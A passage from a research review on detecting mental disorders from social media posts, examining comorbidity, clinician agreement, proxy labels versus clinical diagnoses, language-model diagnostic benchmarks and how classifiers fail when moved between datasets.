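The rates vary partly because the researchers counted different things. UK Biobank's figure covers six conditions, while the Australian figure covers eleven and does not apply the rules that stop a clinician from giving one diagnosis when another already explains the symptoms. *Psychiatric comorbidity* uses Dutch survey data to show that the rate also depends partly on how the manuals define disorders. For example, insomnia and poor concentration count towards both major depression and generalised anxiety disorder, so someone with one of these disorders may already meet some of the criteria for the other.

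Depression and anxiety, which classifiers often confuse, overlap heavily. Of the Australians with generalised anxiety disorder, 45% also had major depression. Only 20% of those with generalised anxiety disorder and 25% of those with major depression had no other disorder. PTSD occurred alone more often, in 37% of cases.

These figures count people rather than posts, so it would be a mistake to put them straight into the formula, where 46% would give a ceiling of 77%. Comorbidity can overstate how ambiguous posts are, because a man with depression and PTSD may write one post about nightmares and another about not getting out of bed, each of which fits only one condition. It can also understate the ambiguity, because a man with depression alone may write "can't sleep, can't focus, everything is too much", which fits several conditions. The value of c depends on the length of the posts and on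 which conditions a dataset includes. Several readers could estimate it by marking every condition that each post in a sample fits.

### How far clinicians agree

A label based on a diagnosis can be no more reliable than the diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports a large test of diagnostic reliability, done before the American Psychiatric Association published the DSM-5, the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual. At 11 academic centres, two clinicians separately interviewed each patient in their usual way, without knowing the patient's earlier diagnoses. The researchers kept patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms in the sample.

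| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites | Kappa at individual sites |
|---|---|---|
| Autism spectrum disorder (children) | 0.69 | 0.66, 0.72 |
| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.63, 0.69 |
| ADHD (children) | 0.61 | 0.45, 0.71 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34, 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39, 0.50 |
| Major depression (adults) | 0.28 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.27, 0.42 |
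| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site only |

Kappa is easier to interpret when converted to a probability. If a share p of patients receives a diagnosis, and one clinician has given it to a patient, the chance that a second clinician will too is p + kappa × (1 − p). At the Houston site, clinicians diagnosed major depression in 36% of patients and kappa was 0.25, so the chance was 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.64, or 52%. It was 82% for PTSD at the same site and 36% for generalised anxiety disorder in Philadelphia.

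A program that copied one Houston clinician's depression verdicts perfectly would therefore have a precision and recall of 52%, and an F1 of 0.52, when scored against the other clinician. A program that combined many clinicians' judgements could score higher, because it could agree with each of them more often than they agree with one another. Still, an F1 of 0.91 for depression on Reddit posts is far above the agreement between the two Houston clinicians.

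The trial's researchers attribute much of the disagreement to comorbidity. At Houston, most patients with PTSD, depression, alcohol use disorder or generalised anxiety had at least two of the four. If one clinician records all four and a colleague decides that PTSD explains all the symptoms, they agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three. The low kappas may therefore reflect disagreement about how to name symptoms that both clinicians noticed.

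*The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, estimates that two-thirds of patients in a general practice would get a reliable main diagnosis at the first visit, though major depression is among the exceptions. Someone who writes "I was diagnosed with depression" on Reddit may have seen a clinician many times, which should make the diagnosis more reliable than one based on a single interview. But many depression labels aren't based on a diagnosis.

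Clinicians and classifiers both have trouble with depression, but PTSD is hard mainly for classifiers. It was among the most reliable diagnoses in the trial, though only veterans' hospitals and an affiliated clinic tested it. Yet it had one of the lowest F1 scores in Islam and colleagues' test and the lowest in Zanwar and colleagues'. Disagreement among clinicians can't explain those scores. Too few examples and too little evidence in the posts are likelier causes.

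### What a kappa of 0.92 measures

Hasan and colleagues report kappas of 0.92 and 0.91 for their seven-category dataset, far higher than any in the clinicians' trial. Two of the researchers, both computer scientists, independently sorted a sample of 1,050 posts into the categories. They assigned a post to a disorder if its writer reported the diagnosis or its symptoms, described lasting distress, mentioned drugs commonly used for the condition, or asked for help with it.

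The paper's two agreement figures, 93.33% and 92.19%, almost certainly measure how often each annotator chose the category that the dataset had already assigned. The paper calls them agreement between annotators, but two people have only one level of agreement with each other. The percentages also yield the published kappas if chance agreement is one in seven, as expected when comparing a reader with a dataset of seven equal categories. For example, (0.9333 − 0.1429) ÷ (1 − 0.1429) = 0.922.

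The check still suggests that about 7% of the posts don't look like their category to a reader, which gives a rough value for q of 0.93. RoBERTa, with an average F1 of 0.95, seems to have matched the dataset's labels slightly more often than the researchers did. The gap is small, and the researchers may have made mistakes. But we would also expect this gap if the model had learned cues to a post's forum that no reader would treat as evidence of illness.

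Neither kappa measures whether the writer has the condition. A man who wrongly believes he has ADHD and asks r/ADHD how to get help for it meets the labeling criteria. So does a woman who calls her mood swings bipolar but would get a different diagnosis from a psychiatrist. Hasan and colleagues' readers only had to agree on what a post was about, which is much easier than agreeing on a diagnosis, as the clinicians in the field trial had to do for people they had interviewed.

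### Who discloses, and how much their posts reveal

*How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines people who announce a diagnosis online. The researchers searched Reddit for posts from 2024 that contained both a mental-health term and a phrase such as "was diagnosed with", and found matching posts by 83,140 authors.

The researchers excluded most of the users when they looked for real disclosures. Requiring at least 20 posts, and a condition named in the same post as the phrase, left 10,088 users. Requiring an explicit claim about oneself left 3,784. Restricting the group to eight common conditions, and to people with at least five earlier posts, left 1,881. The researchers then removed 977 of those, or 52%, because the disclosing post mentioned more than one of the eight conditions. Mentioning a condition isn't the same as having it, but the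 figure suggests that a dataset with one label per person leaves out a large share of the people who disclose.

After two smaller exclusions, 739 authors remained, and more than half (389) had disclosed ADHD. Only 63 had disclosed depression and 30 anxiety, although both are among the most common disorders in population surveys. The rule excluding people who mentioned several conditions probably removed many with depression or anxiety, since both often occur with other conditions. A classifier trained on this sample would learn from a mix of conditions unlike that found in clinics.

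Ma and colleagues then removed each author's disclosure and searched the other posts for words and phrases expressing four or five typical difficulties of the condition, such as fear of abandonment for borderline personality disorder. These were rare. Even in the period before disclosure when they were most common, they appeared about once in every 28 posts for ADHD and about once in every five for bipolar and borderline personality disorder.

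The true rates are higher, because the word lists found only 37% of what human readers found in a test sample. But even if the lists missed two-thirds of the relevant language, most posts by someone with ADHD would contain nothing specific to ADHD. When researchers label every post with its writer's diagnosis, most of the posts can't support the label, which limits the score even if the diagnosis is correct. The same scarcity may help explain why posts only weakly predict people's questionnaire scores.

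Collecting posts from just before a disclosure may not help much. Ma and colleagues compared each author's posts from the month before disclosure with posts from six to twelve months before it. They found no statistically significant difference for any of the eight conditions, although some groups were very small. They warn that models trained on people who disclose may learn what those people choose to show on a platform instead of the condition itself.

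### Letting a model give several labels

Some researchers think the underlying problem is forcing each post into one category. A multi-label model can give the invented woman both anxiety and depression, and if the dataset also records both, the ceiling of 1 − c ÷ 2 no longer applies.

In *Detecting Mental Disorders in Social Media Using a Transformer-Based Ensemble*, Ovcharuk, Mazurets and colleagues trained five copies of DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, one each for depression, anxiety, panic disorder, narcissistic disorder and anger (intermittent explosive disorder). Each copy makes a yes-or-no decision about its own condition, so a post can get anything from no labels to five. The researchers set each model's threshold to maximize the sum of recall and the share of correctly rejected posts. The average F1 was 0.930, and they conclude that separate yes-or-no decisions greatly reduce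 confusion between similar conditions.

The experiment can't show whether the five models are good at finding conditions that occur together, because every text in the data has only one label. That label guarantees that the named condition is present but doesn't rule out others. A model that correctly found depression in an "anxiety" tweet would be marked wrong.

The comparison with multi-class models is also weak, because the multi-class scores, about 0.65 to 0.90, come from other studies that used different data and set a harder task. The test sets here have only 45 to 83 texts each, split about evenly between yes and no. The narcissism model made no errors in one run, which the researchers suspect may reflect a lack of variety in the tweets. The anxiety model missed "I am worried that I cannot cope with my anxiety", apparently because of the word "cannot".

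Making a separate decision for each condition also increases false alarms. Suppose each of the five models wrongly flags 7% of texts from people with no condition, which is roughly what an F1 of 0.93 implies on balanced data. If the errors were independent, 1 − 0.93⁵, or 30%, of these texts would get at least one label. In practice, the models would often wrongly flag the same texts, so the figure would be lower, but still well above 7%.

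Ovcharuk and colleagues had to use single labels because data with complete labels are so scarce. *ReDSM5* (2025) offers a way around the problem by labelling symptoms instead of diagnoses. A licensed psychologist marked sentences in Reddit posts for the nine symptoms that the DSM-5 lists for depression, and one post can show several. Symptom labels are easier to defend than diagnoses because a reader can judge whether a sentence describes insomnia without deciding what is causing it. However, the work is slow, and this dataset covers only depression. A list of symptoms also doesn't show how long they have lasted, which a diagnosis usually depends on.

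### When the description is complete

Posts leave out much of what a clinician would ask about, and this missing information could explain part of the confusion between conditions. *MENTALBENCH* (2026) tests large language models on case descriptions that include this information. A psychiatrist helped turn the DSM-5 criteria for 23 disorders into a structured set of rules, including rules for telling similar disorders apart. Language models then used those rules to write 24,750 fictional cases, each with four possible diagnoses to choose from.

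In 13,050 of the cases, a patient describes symptoms that two disorders share, plus the detail that rules one of them out. For instance, how long psychotic symptoms continued without a mood episode can distinguish schizoaffective disorder from depression. Another 6,525 cases leave out the deciding detail, so both diagnoses are correct. The instructions allowed one or more answers, and a response counted as correct only if it matched the correct set exactly.

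| Model | Deciding detail given, one correct diagnosis | Deciding detail missing, two correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 77.7% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 28.6% | 54.2% |

Even when given the deciding detail, the best model was wrong on more than one case in five. Most errors consisted of naming too many diagnoses. Six of the tested models included the correct diagnosis in 93% to 96% of their answers, but they often added a second one that the detail should have ruled out. Models that did well on one kind of case generally did badly on the other, which suggests that much of the difference between them is in how readily they give a second diagnosis. The models often confused major depression with bipolar disorder and with adjustment disorder, a reaction to a stressful event.

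All the models did much better on the complete cases when the instructions said that exactly one answer was correct. A multi-class classifier always has that advantage, because its format allows only one condition.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. The cases are also tidier than real ones, since language models wrote them to satisfy a written rule, and each is 150 to 200 words about symptoms alone. Few people mention in a post how many weeks they have felt this way.

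## Tests against clinical diagnoses and questionnaires

Most of the scores so far measure how well a model reproduces labels that researchers inferred from people's posts. In a smaller group of studies, researchers asked people for permission to use their posts, then compared the model's output with a diagnosis or questionnaire results. These studies report lower scores, sometimes no better than chance. Some of their samples are small or uneven, so the low scores need as much checking as the high ones.

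### Three proxy labels and one group of patients

Many doubts about proxy labels go back to an experiment on schizophrenia by De Choudhury's group and psychiatrists at a New York hospital. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) trained four models and tested all four on the same patients.

Three of the four models were trained on Twitter users with proxy labels. The first used 861 followers of a support organisation for people with schizophrenia and their carers. The second used 412 people who had tweeted that they had a schizophrenia diagnosis. The third used 153 people whose claims two psychiatrists judged genuine after reading each claim with the ten posts before it and the ten after. The fourth model was trained on 68 patients with a clinical diagnosis and 46 healthy volunteers, who had donated their Facebook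 or Twitter archives. All four models used counts of common words and phrases, plus scores for categories such as anger.

The test used 20 other patients and 9 other volunteers. The table compares the results with those from cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train a model on most of a dataset and test it on the rest. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

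| Training data | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on patients | Patients found, of 20 | Volunteers wrongly flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of the organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-reported diagnoses | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Self-reports that psychiatrists accepted | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnosed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The model that scored best in cross-validation did worst on the patients. Its AUC of 0.20 means that it gave a healthy volunteer a higher schizophrenia score than a patient in four out of five pairs. Guessing would give an AUC of about 0.5, so the model had learned a pattern that tended to rank the two groups in the wrong order.

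Carers, clinicians and campaigners also follow support organisations, and the model's strongest signs of "schizophrenia" included "mental health", "help", "illness" and "thanks". It treated swearing as a sign that a user was a control. The real patients seldom discussed mental health online, and the model classed one patient who swore a lot as healthy. It also flagged a volunteer who had joked about being mentally ill in a post about phone settings.

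F1 scores make this failure look much smaller than it was. The model trained on psychiatrist-approved self-reports had an F1 of 0.70 on the test, compared with 0.80 for the patient-trained model. But patients outnumbered volunteers by more than two to one, so labelling everyone a patient would have given an F1 of 0.82, higher than either model's.

### How much 29 people can show

The test included only 29 people, so its AUCs are uncertain. A standard formula gives rough 95% intervals of 0.01 to 0.39 for the follower model, 0.15 to 0.61 for self-reports, 0.28 to 0.74 for approved self-reports and 0.67 to 0.97 for the patient-trained model. Each proxy model's cross-validation score is above the top of its interval, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

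Ernala and colleagues conclude that self-reports checked by clinicians are the best proxy, but the test is too small to rank the proxies. Their evidence is that the model trained on checked self-reports found three more patients than the one trained on unchecked self-reports, and wrongly flagged one more volunteer.

A more serious objection is that the proxy models were trained on tweets, while 99% of the posts in the patient dataset came from Facebook. Most of the patients also had private accounts, and people write differently for friends than for the public. A change of platform can lower a model's score even if every label is correct.

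Ernala and colleagues compared Facebook and Twitter text using vectors that represent the meanings of words. The similarity between the platforms was 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for volunteers, where 1 is the maximum, so they treated the platforms as equivalent. This is weak evidence of equivalence, because on a similar measure the followers' tweets had a similarity of 0.907 to the patients' posts, which the researchers cite as evidence that those two datasets differ.

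The mix of platforms may also have helped the patient-trained model. Of the 55 volunteers, 42% donated Twitter archives, compared with 17% of the 88 patients. A rule that ignored the text and labelled every Facebook user a patient and every Twitter user healthy would have an AUC of about 0.62 on the whole group. Some of the 0.82 could therefore come from recognising the platform.

The experiment still shows that a high score on proxy labels doesn't guarantee that a model will work on patients. It can't show how much of the failure came from the labels and how much from the platform. Separating the two would require patients' tweets or proxy labels collected on Facebook.

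### Questionnaires on Twitter

Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues avoided the platform problem by using Twitter throughout (*Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, 2022). They recruited 1,450 users, nearly all through a site that pays people for small online tasks, and analysed the 1,006 who passed an attention check and had enough tweets in English. Each participant filled in nine questionnaires about symptoms and traits and gave the researchers access to their account.

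The researchers measured how often each person used different kinds of words, such as negative emotion words and first-person pronouns. They trained a model to predict depression scores on 70% of the participants and tested it on the other 30%. Then they used the model, without retraining it, to predict the participants' scores on the other eight questionnaires.

| Questionnaire | Share of variance explained by the depression model |
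|---|---|
| Generalised anxiety | 4.1% |
| Schizotypy (traits resembling mild psychotic symptoms) | 3.5% |
| Depression | 2.5% |
| Social anxiety | 2.5% |
| Eating disorders | 1.1% |
| Obsessive-compulsive symptoms | 1.1% |
| Apathy | 0.8% |
| Alcohol abuse, impulsivity | none |

A model that explains 2.5% of the variance accounts for 2.5% of the differences between people's scores, which makes it nearly useless for judging an individual. If depression scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, guessing the average for everyone would typically be off by 10 points, and using the model would be off by 9.9. Age and gender alone explained 3.9% of the variance, and adding the text raised this to 4.5%.

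The model was also no more accurate for depression than for several other problems. Psychologists have long linked depression to frequent use of "I" and "me", but when Kelley and colleagues trained a separate model for each questionnaire, the procedure selected these pronouns more consistently for generalised anxiety, schizotypy and eating disorders than for depression. This suggests that a classifier would have difficulty choosing between conditions. Some of the overlap may come from the questionnaires, since people who scored high on one tended to score high on the others.

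The method was fairly simple, and other software might extract more from the same tweets. The amount of text mattered a little. Some participants had written only 43 words in the year. Even among the quarter of users with the most data, though, the model explained just 4.3% of the variance.

### Labels taken from the same tweets

Kelley and colleagues then copied the easier way of finding cases by labelling participants as depressed if any of their tweets contained a word beginning with "depress". This label applied to 44% of the sample. They removed all tweets from the days when the word appeared, so that the text would not give away the label. They trained one model to predict these labels and another of the same type to predict whether participants scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for depression.

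| Source of the label | Accuracy | AUC | Recall | Share of non-cases correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A keyword in the tweets | 83.6% | 0.83 | 76.9% | 88.9% |
| The depression questionnaire | 57% | 0.57 | 52% | 63% |

The people and the method were the same, so the extra 27 points came from how a case was defined. Only half of the people who used the keyword met the questionnaire's cut-off. The published recall and rejection rates suggest that roughly 45% of all participants met it, including about 41% of those who never used the keyword. Mentioning depression was therefore only slight evidence of having it.

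The high score is circular because the label and the evidence both come from the person's tweets. Someone who tweets about depression on Monday probably tweets about therapy or a friend's medication on other days, so deleting Monday's tweets leaves plenty of clues to the label. The model can learn to recognise people who talk about mental health without learning much about who is ill.

The amount people post could contribute too. About 2% of the days with tweets contained the keyword. If everyone had a 2% chance of using the word on each day they tweeted, someone who tweeted on 10 days would have an 18% chance of using it at least once, and someone who tweeted on 100 days would have an 87% chance. A model could then predict the label well from how much someone writes. Kelley and colleagues included word counts in their measures but didn't test this explanation.

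Forum labels are more directly circular, because the post a model has to classify is also the source of its label. Self-reported diagnoses are in between. "I was diagnosed with depression" is much better evidence than a single use of "depressed", so the gap for those datasets may be smaller than 27 points. But people who announce a diagnosis still discuss mental health in public, and a tool for finding undiagnosed people needs to work on people who don't.

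Phiri, Makowa and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when they combined 36 studies of depression in *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning*. They converted each result into a correlation, which averaged 0.47 in the 16 studies that used a standard questionnaire or formal diagnostic criteria, and 0.72 in the 20 that relied on diagnosis statements or didn't specify a measure. Those averages correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.78 and 0.93.

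Even the lower average is probably too high. Phiri and colleagues used the best-performing model from any study that compared several, which favours models that scored well by chance. The studies also varied greatly, and those with questionnaires may differ from the others in platform and method as well as labels. Five studies of private platforms averaged 0.37, against 0.67 for 28 studies of public ones, but the review doesn't separate this difference from the effect of the labels.

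### Facebook posts and medical records

The more encouraging evidence comes mostly from Facebook. Privacy International's *Researchers attempt to predict depression from Facebook posts* summarises a 2018 study, led by Johannes Eichstaedt, of patients at a Philadelphia emergency department who shared their Facebook histories and medical records. The final sample had 683 people, 114 of them with a recorded diagnosis of depression, a proportion chosen to approximate how common depression is in the general population.

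The model had an AUC of 0.69 using only what patients had written before the diagnosis first appeared in their records. Predictors of depression included first-person pronouns and words about loneliness and hostility. The score is clearly better than chance, and it is free of the circularity in the keyword experiment because the labels didn't come from the posts.

The score is still modest for judging individuals. If the model's scores followed bell curves of the same width in patients with and without depression, a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of those without it would find about 28% of those with it. Among 1,000 such patients, 167 of them depressed, the model would correctly flag 47 and wrongly flag 83.

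The study also reported that the model was about as accurate as screening questionnaires when both were scored against medical records. This comparison favours the model, because a record can miss depression that a patient never mentioned to a doctor, and a questionnaire that correctly detects it is then scored as wrong. According to a press release carried by Medical Xpress, diagnoses in records don't always meet the standard of a structured interview, and the sample was entirely urban.

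Merchant, Asch, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2019) extended the method to 21 kinds of medical condition in *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, linking the Facebook posts of 999 consenting patients to their medical records. AUC was 0.66 for anxiety, 0.64 for depression and 0.58 for psychoses. The posts predicted each of these better than age, sex and race did, but diabetes, at 0.74, was easier to predict than any of the mental illnesses.

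Researchers judge such AUCs by different standards. Merchant and colleagues count an AUC of 0.65 or more as strong, because body-mass index predicted diabetes in their sample with an AUC of only 0.64. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* (2025) cites 0.70 as the threshold for "sufficient" discrimination. Kelley and colleagues point out that weak predictors are normal in psychiatry. Adverse childhood experiences, for example, predict mental health problems at age 18 with an AUC of about 0.58. A weak signal can still help researchers compare large groups, but it is a poor basis for labelling an individual.

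### Telling two illnesses apart

All of these studies compare one condition with everyone else. Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues came closer to the multi-class task in *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* (2020). They collected private Facebook messages and posted photographs from 79 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder, 74 with a mood disorder (mostly major depression) and 70 healthy volunteers. The patients' data came from the 18 months before their first psychiatric hospitalisation.

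The model distinguished people with mood disorders from volunteers with an AUC of 0.77, people with schizophrenia-related disorders from volunteers with an AUC of 0.76, and the two patient groups from each other with an AUC of 0.72. When it classified people into all three groups at once, it was right for 52% of those with schizophrenia-related disorders, 57% of those with mood disorders and 56% of the volunteers. Overall accuracy was about 55%, compared with 35% for always choosing the largest group. This is far below the scores of 0.84 to 0.95 for sorting Reddit posts into six or seven categories.

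Birnbaum and colleagues then read the medical records of people whom the model repeatedly misclassified. It had placed eight people with schizophrenia-related disorders in the mood group, and seven of them had significant mood symptoms. It had also placed three people with mood disorders in the schizophrenia group, and two of them had heard voices or other sounds that weren't there. Some of these errors may reflect real symptoms that a single diagnostic label didn't cover.

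A sex imbalance weakens the comparison between the two illnesses, because men made up 67% of the schizophrenia group but 27% of the mood disorder group. A rule that labelled every man "schizophrenia" and every woman "mood disorder" would have an AUC of 0.70, almost the same as the model's 0.72. The researchers found few links between sex and individual language measures within each group, which is somewhat reassuring, but a model that combines many measures can pick up sex differences too small to show in any one of them. The result for mood disorders against volunteers is more convincing because those groups had almost the same share of men.

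The messages were also private, written to people the participants knew. A company that analyses public posts would have less revealing text, so its classifier would probably score lower.

### Language models and text written on request

The studies described above that used clinical diagnoses analyzed word counts, word categories or groups of related words. Language models capture more of a text's meaning, so they might find a signal that the older methods missed.

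On social media posts, the gain so far looks small. *Head versus heart* (2022) compares methods for predicting depression scores from Facebook posts. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.28 with word categories and 0.31 with BERT. Age and gender alone gave 0.25, and combining them with BERT gave 0.32, which explains about 10% of the variance in scores. That is better than Kelley and colleagues achieved on Twitter.

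*Transforming social media text into predictive tools for depression through AI* (2025) follows a questionnaire more closely, using language models to estimate a person's answers to the Beck Depression Inventory-II, a standard measure of depressive symptoms. For each question, one step finds the most relevant of the user's posts and a second estimates the answer from them. The answers produce a total score. This is easier to check than a bare label of "depression", because a reader can look at the posts behind each answer. The method doesn't help with questions about sleep or appetite if the person never posted about them.

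Language models do much better when people have been asked for the relevant information. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (2026) reviews several such studies. In one, hospital patients completed unfinished sentences, and a language model predicted depression with an AUC of 0.72 without examples and 0.75 with a few. Training a simple classifier on the model's representations of the text raised this to 0.84. In another study, a language model estimated the severity of social anxiety from interviews, and its estimates correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.79.

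These studies cover different people and problems, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.31 from Facebook. But they make it less likely that weak software is the main obstacle. Facebook posts may lack the needed information, since a person may never mention a fear of parties that an interviewer would ask about.

Simple measures of tone have also given weak results on Bluesky and Reddit. Rutter, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression*, recruited people aged 50 and over who agreed to share their posts, 210 on Bluesky and 688 on Reddit. On Bluesky, people who reported ever having had a diagnosis of depression wrote slightly more negative posts, with a correlation of 0.16. On Reddit, the correlation between current symptoms and negative posts was 0.09, and was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number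 of tests.

Rutter and colleagues also counted phrases typical of distorted thinking, such as sweeping statements about "everybody" or "nobody". Their earlier work on Twitter had found more of these among people with depression. This time they found no link with diagnosis on Reddit. On Bluesky, people with a diagnosis used fewer of these phrases, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They weren't testing a classifier, and timing may have weakened the results, because their questionnaire covers the previous two weeks while the posts went back as far as each account's available history.

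### The case for validated measures

Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, argue that this field should measure mental health the way clinical psychologists do, using validated interviews or questionnaires, meaning ones tested to check that they measure what they should. Forum names have had no such testing, and even people's own reports of a past depression diagnosis agree only modestly with structured interviews.

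They also recommend scores instead of categories. Kelley and colleagues set the cut-off for depression at 50, so people who scored 49 and 51 got opposite labels, while people who scored 51 and 75 got the same one. Symptoms can also cross a threshold from one week to the next. A model that predicts severity doesn't have to treat a small change in score as the difference between ill and well.

Their third recommendation is to measure problems that cut across diagnoses, such as avoidance or negative mood. Someone with one anxiety disorder is about six times as likely as other people to have another. If text mainly reflects general distress, as Kelley and colleagues' results suggest, using a model to measure distress would be more defensible than using it to choose between depression and anxiety.

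Shani and Stade cite evidence that depression questionnaires partly capture anxiety or general distress, and that one designed for family doctors' patients can work badly in a psychiatric clinic. Inconsistent answers also limit how well any model can predict a questionnaire's scores. The highest possible correlation is the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, a measure of its consistency from 0 to 1. With a reliability of 0.8, the limit is 0.89. Correcting Kelley and colleagues' correlation of 0.16 for this would raise it only to 0.18, so inconsistent answers can't explain why the prediction was so weak.

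Because interviews are expensive, Shani and Stade suggest that researchers improve their measures one step at a time. A team that can't afford to interview thousands of people could interview a subset and check how often its proxy label is right. This would be a cheap addition to many of the Reddit datasets if their makers could contact the users.

### What a study of several conditions would need

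None of the studies above combines clinical diagnoses of several conditions with public posts from one platform. A study that did could show how often a classifier confuses depression with anxiety or PTSD in people whose diagnoses are known.

A reliable test would give every participant the same structured interview covering every condition, and would record all of their diagnoses. The patients misclassified in Birnbaum and colleagues' study show that a single label leaves out information. A second clinician would need to re-interview some participants, because a model's score for depression means little without knowing how often two clinicians agree. The interviews should also take place close to when the posts were written.

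Patients and controls would have to come from the same platform and be similar in age and sex, or researchers would at least have to report how well age and sex alone predict the diagnosis. The controls should include people with other problems, such as grief or chronic pain, as well as volunteers who passed a psychiatric screening, because separating patients from unusually healthy people isn't a realistic test.

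The study would also have to be large. Estimating a recall of about 60% to within ten points takes about 90 test participants with each condition. If the researchers kept a fifth of the sample for testing, as Ernala and colleagues did, they would need around 450 people per condition. Birnbaum and colleagues had fewer than 80 per condition. The researchers would have to recruit people with rare conditions through clinics, then adjust precision to match how common each condition is among the platform's users.

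Estimates of how many cases a model finds should also include people who post too little to analyse. Of the 1,143 patients who gave Merchant and colleagues both their posts and their medical records, 999 (87%) had written enough. A model that found 70% of the cases among those 999 would find about 61% of all cases, if illness were equally common among people who post very little.

De Choudhury recommends building shared datasets from people who knowingly donate their posts and agree to add clinical information. Privacy is the main difficulty, since a few sentences can identify their author. Shani and Stade suggest releasing measurements of the text, such as word counts or a language model's numerical representations, and keeping the text private. That would let other teams test many kinds of classifier, but they couldn't read the posts behind a wrong prediction. Ernala and colleagues read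 such posts and discovered that their model had flagged a joke.

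## Tests on other platforms, later periods and other languages

A company that adopts a mental-health classifier will usually run it on posts unlike the ones it was trained on. Researchers call this difference dataset shift. It has three forms, which often occur together.

The mix of conditions can change, which lowers precision for those that become rarer. The style and subject of the text can also change, as when a model trained on long Reddit posts is used to label tweets. Finally, the same words can stop predicting the same label. In the invented example, 8 of the 26 posts containing "nightmares" were labelled PTSD. On a forum for horror games the share might be close to zero, and detecting that would require new labelled posts.

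Most research avoids the problem of transfer by using posts from a single platform, usually in English. Of the 47 studies that Cao and colleagues reviewed, only eight combined data from several platforms and about 90% relied on posts in English, according to Northeastern University's *Key biases in AI models used for detecting depression on social media*.

### Depression models moved between datasets

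Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, trained classifiers to recognise people with depression on one platform and tested them on another. Their published code lists five datasets, two from Twitter and three from Reddit, including SMHD and the 2015 competition data. They found that performance dropped substantially between platforms, and that several confounds can inflate scores within a single dataset.

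A confound here is any difference between the depressed users and the controls that isn't due to depression, such as the topics or dates of their posts. If most of the depressed users' posts came from 2013 and most of the controls' from 2015, a model could tell the groups apart by which films they mention. This would work on a test set from the same collection but not on data where both groups posted in the same period.

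Scores can collapse even without a change of platform. Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, used three Reddit datasets that differ mainly in how their makers chose the users:

- TRT has 6,805 people from r/depression and 57,155 controls from r/AskReddit.
- RSDD has about 9,000 people who reported a diagnosis and 107,000 matched controls, with posts from mental-health forums removed.
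- eRisk 2018 has 214 people who reported a diagnosis and 1,493 controls, with those posts left in.

BERT had an F1 of 0.82 when trained and tested on TRT, but the same trained model scored 0.22 on RSDD and 0.15 on eRisk. Depressed users make up between 8% and 13% of each dataset, so differences in class balance can't explain much of the drop. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the topics and style of the r/AskReddit controls may have made them easy for BERT to recognise.

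They tried to prevent such shortcuts by limiting what the model could use. They wrote search patterns, such as "can't sleep", for each symptom in the PHQ-9, a nine-question form that clinicians use to screen for depression. After filtering out negations and posts about other people, they used the matching posts to train nine small classifiers, one per symptom. A second model then classified users as depressed or not using only the symptom classifiers' outputs for each post, not the text itself, so a user's interest in football or film trivia should have had little influence.

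| Trained on | Tested on | BERT, F1 | Symptom model, F1 | BERT, AUC | Symptom model, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | TRT | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| TRT | RSDD | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| TRT | eRisk | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| RSDD | RSDD | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| RSDD | TRT | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| RSDD | eRisk | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| eRisk | eRisk | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
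| eRisk | RSDD | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| eRisk | TRT | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

BERT has a higher F1 than the symptom model whenever the training and test data come from the same dataset, but a lower F1 in all six transfers between datasets, so a researcher who tested only within one dataset would pick the model that does worse on other datasets.

The symptom model's advantage over BERT is smaller than the F1 scores suggest. Averaged over the six transfers, AUC was 0.83 for the symptom model and 0.80 for BERT. When trained on TRT and tested on eRisk, BERT still had an AUC of 0.84, so it ranked most depressed users above most controls, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. Resetting the cut-off with some labelled eRisk users might recover much of the lost F1. Counting pattern matches, with a threshold set on TRT, gave F1 scores of 0.38 on eRisk and 0.35 on RSDD, higher than either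 model scored after training on TRT.

All three datasets use proxy labels, so a model that transfers well among them may still fail on patients, as the proxy-trained models of Ernala and colleagues did.

### Outside tests of multi-class models

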